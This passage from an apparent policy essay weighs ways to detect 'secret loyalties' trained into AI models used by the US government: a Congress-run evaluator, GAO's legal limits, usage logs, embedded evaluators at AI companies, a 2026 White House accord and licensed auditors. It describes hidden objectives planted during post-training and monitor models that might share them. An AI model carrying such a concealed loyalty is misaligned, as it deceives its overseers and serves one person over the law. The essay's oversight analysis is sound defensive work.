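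The executive branch is also less united than the argument implies. A president would want to know about a model loyal to an ambitious cabinet secretary, and rival agencies often distrust each other. A new administration would have strong reason to look for loyalty to the old one. The incentive problem is therefore worst when the model is loyal to the sitting president or a close aide, which is also when the White House's influence over CAISI matters most.

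### An evaluator under Congress, and other ideas

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the president's control, within the Government Accountability Office or as a new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions that most government offices rely on. It would look for loyalty to anyone over the law and the Constitution, report to Congress, and publish what it could. Until then, the foundation wants independent researchers to begin with the commercial products that congressional offices already use.

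It also suggests that AI companies might cooperate, because regular audits would let them tell an official who asks for a secret loyalty that someone would detect it. Current audits are too weak for that to be reliably true, though the request would still carry some risk of exposure.

The majority party's leaders in Congress could press a congressional evaluator to find fault with a president from the other party, or to go easy on one from their own. Giving both parties' leaders the full results would help, as would publishing the test methods in advance while keeping the exact questions secret. The evaluator would also have to compete for staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at a House hearing that the experts the government needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

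Congress also probably couldn't give GAO a veto over an agency's purchase. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove him. Congress could instead forbid an agency to spend money on a model until GAO had reported on it, and leave the decision to the agency. This would delay purchases and force officials to read any warning, but an agency could still ignore it.

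Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* offers several other options. Congress could expand GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security, or revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its group of technical advisers, which it closed in 1995. Congress could also require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software could flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a body like the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. National security whistleblowers could get a clearer right to speak to Congress.

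The logs would be the most useful of these for investigating the summarising model, because they could preserve each night's intercepts beside the summary. Automatic flagging is riskier, since the model that reads the logs might have the same loyalty as the summarising model. Forethought acknowledges that legislatures often lack the access and capacity for this kind of oversight, and that much of the work is secret. It suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

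Other proposals would strengthen CAISSI without making it independent of the president. Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or Defense, according to Transformer. A move might bring more computing power or expertise, but the centre would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

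### Private examiners and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could be better placed than any government tester to catch a secret loyalty as it is being trained into a model. An evaluator present during post-training could ask why an extra run appeared on the schedule, or watch an engineer regenerate a sample of the synthetic data.

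An AI company decides which outside evaluators to let in. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator can look for hidden objectives only if the terms agreed with the company allow it. An agency that wants to rely on such an evaluator should ask to see those terms and whether the evaluator can report a suspicion to the agency without the company's permission.

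The White House accord is broader. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, under the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It imposes no new regulatory requirements, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control:

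- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord commits companies to monitoring "capabilities and alignment" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to preventing models from hacking. Those passages don't mention hidden objectives. A determined auditor could argue that a secret loyalty is a failure of alignment. But the accord's stated aim is that the technology "behaves as intended", and a model could meet that description while serving a loyalty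 that the company's chief executive planted.

The auditor also assesses only whether the company's controls are operating properly, so it could write a favourable report without ever examining a model for loyalties. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the polluting firms in Gujarat did. The board committee could be an effective check on an executive if it chose the auditor itself, but less so where the executive controls the votes that elect the board.

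CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The board committees are also meant to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

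The draft Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn part of this into law. According to Transformer, the centre would license independent organisations to audit models, and frontier companies would have to use one but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Licensing could exclude auditors who lack the skill or have a financial interest in the result. To be useful against secret loyalties, the licence would also have to require auditors to search for them and publish a detection rate measured on planted examples. Any state law that registers auditors or requires audits needs the same provision, because otherwise an auditor can comply without looking for secret loyalties.
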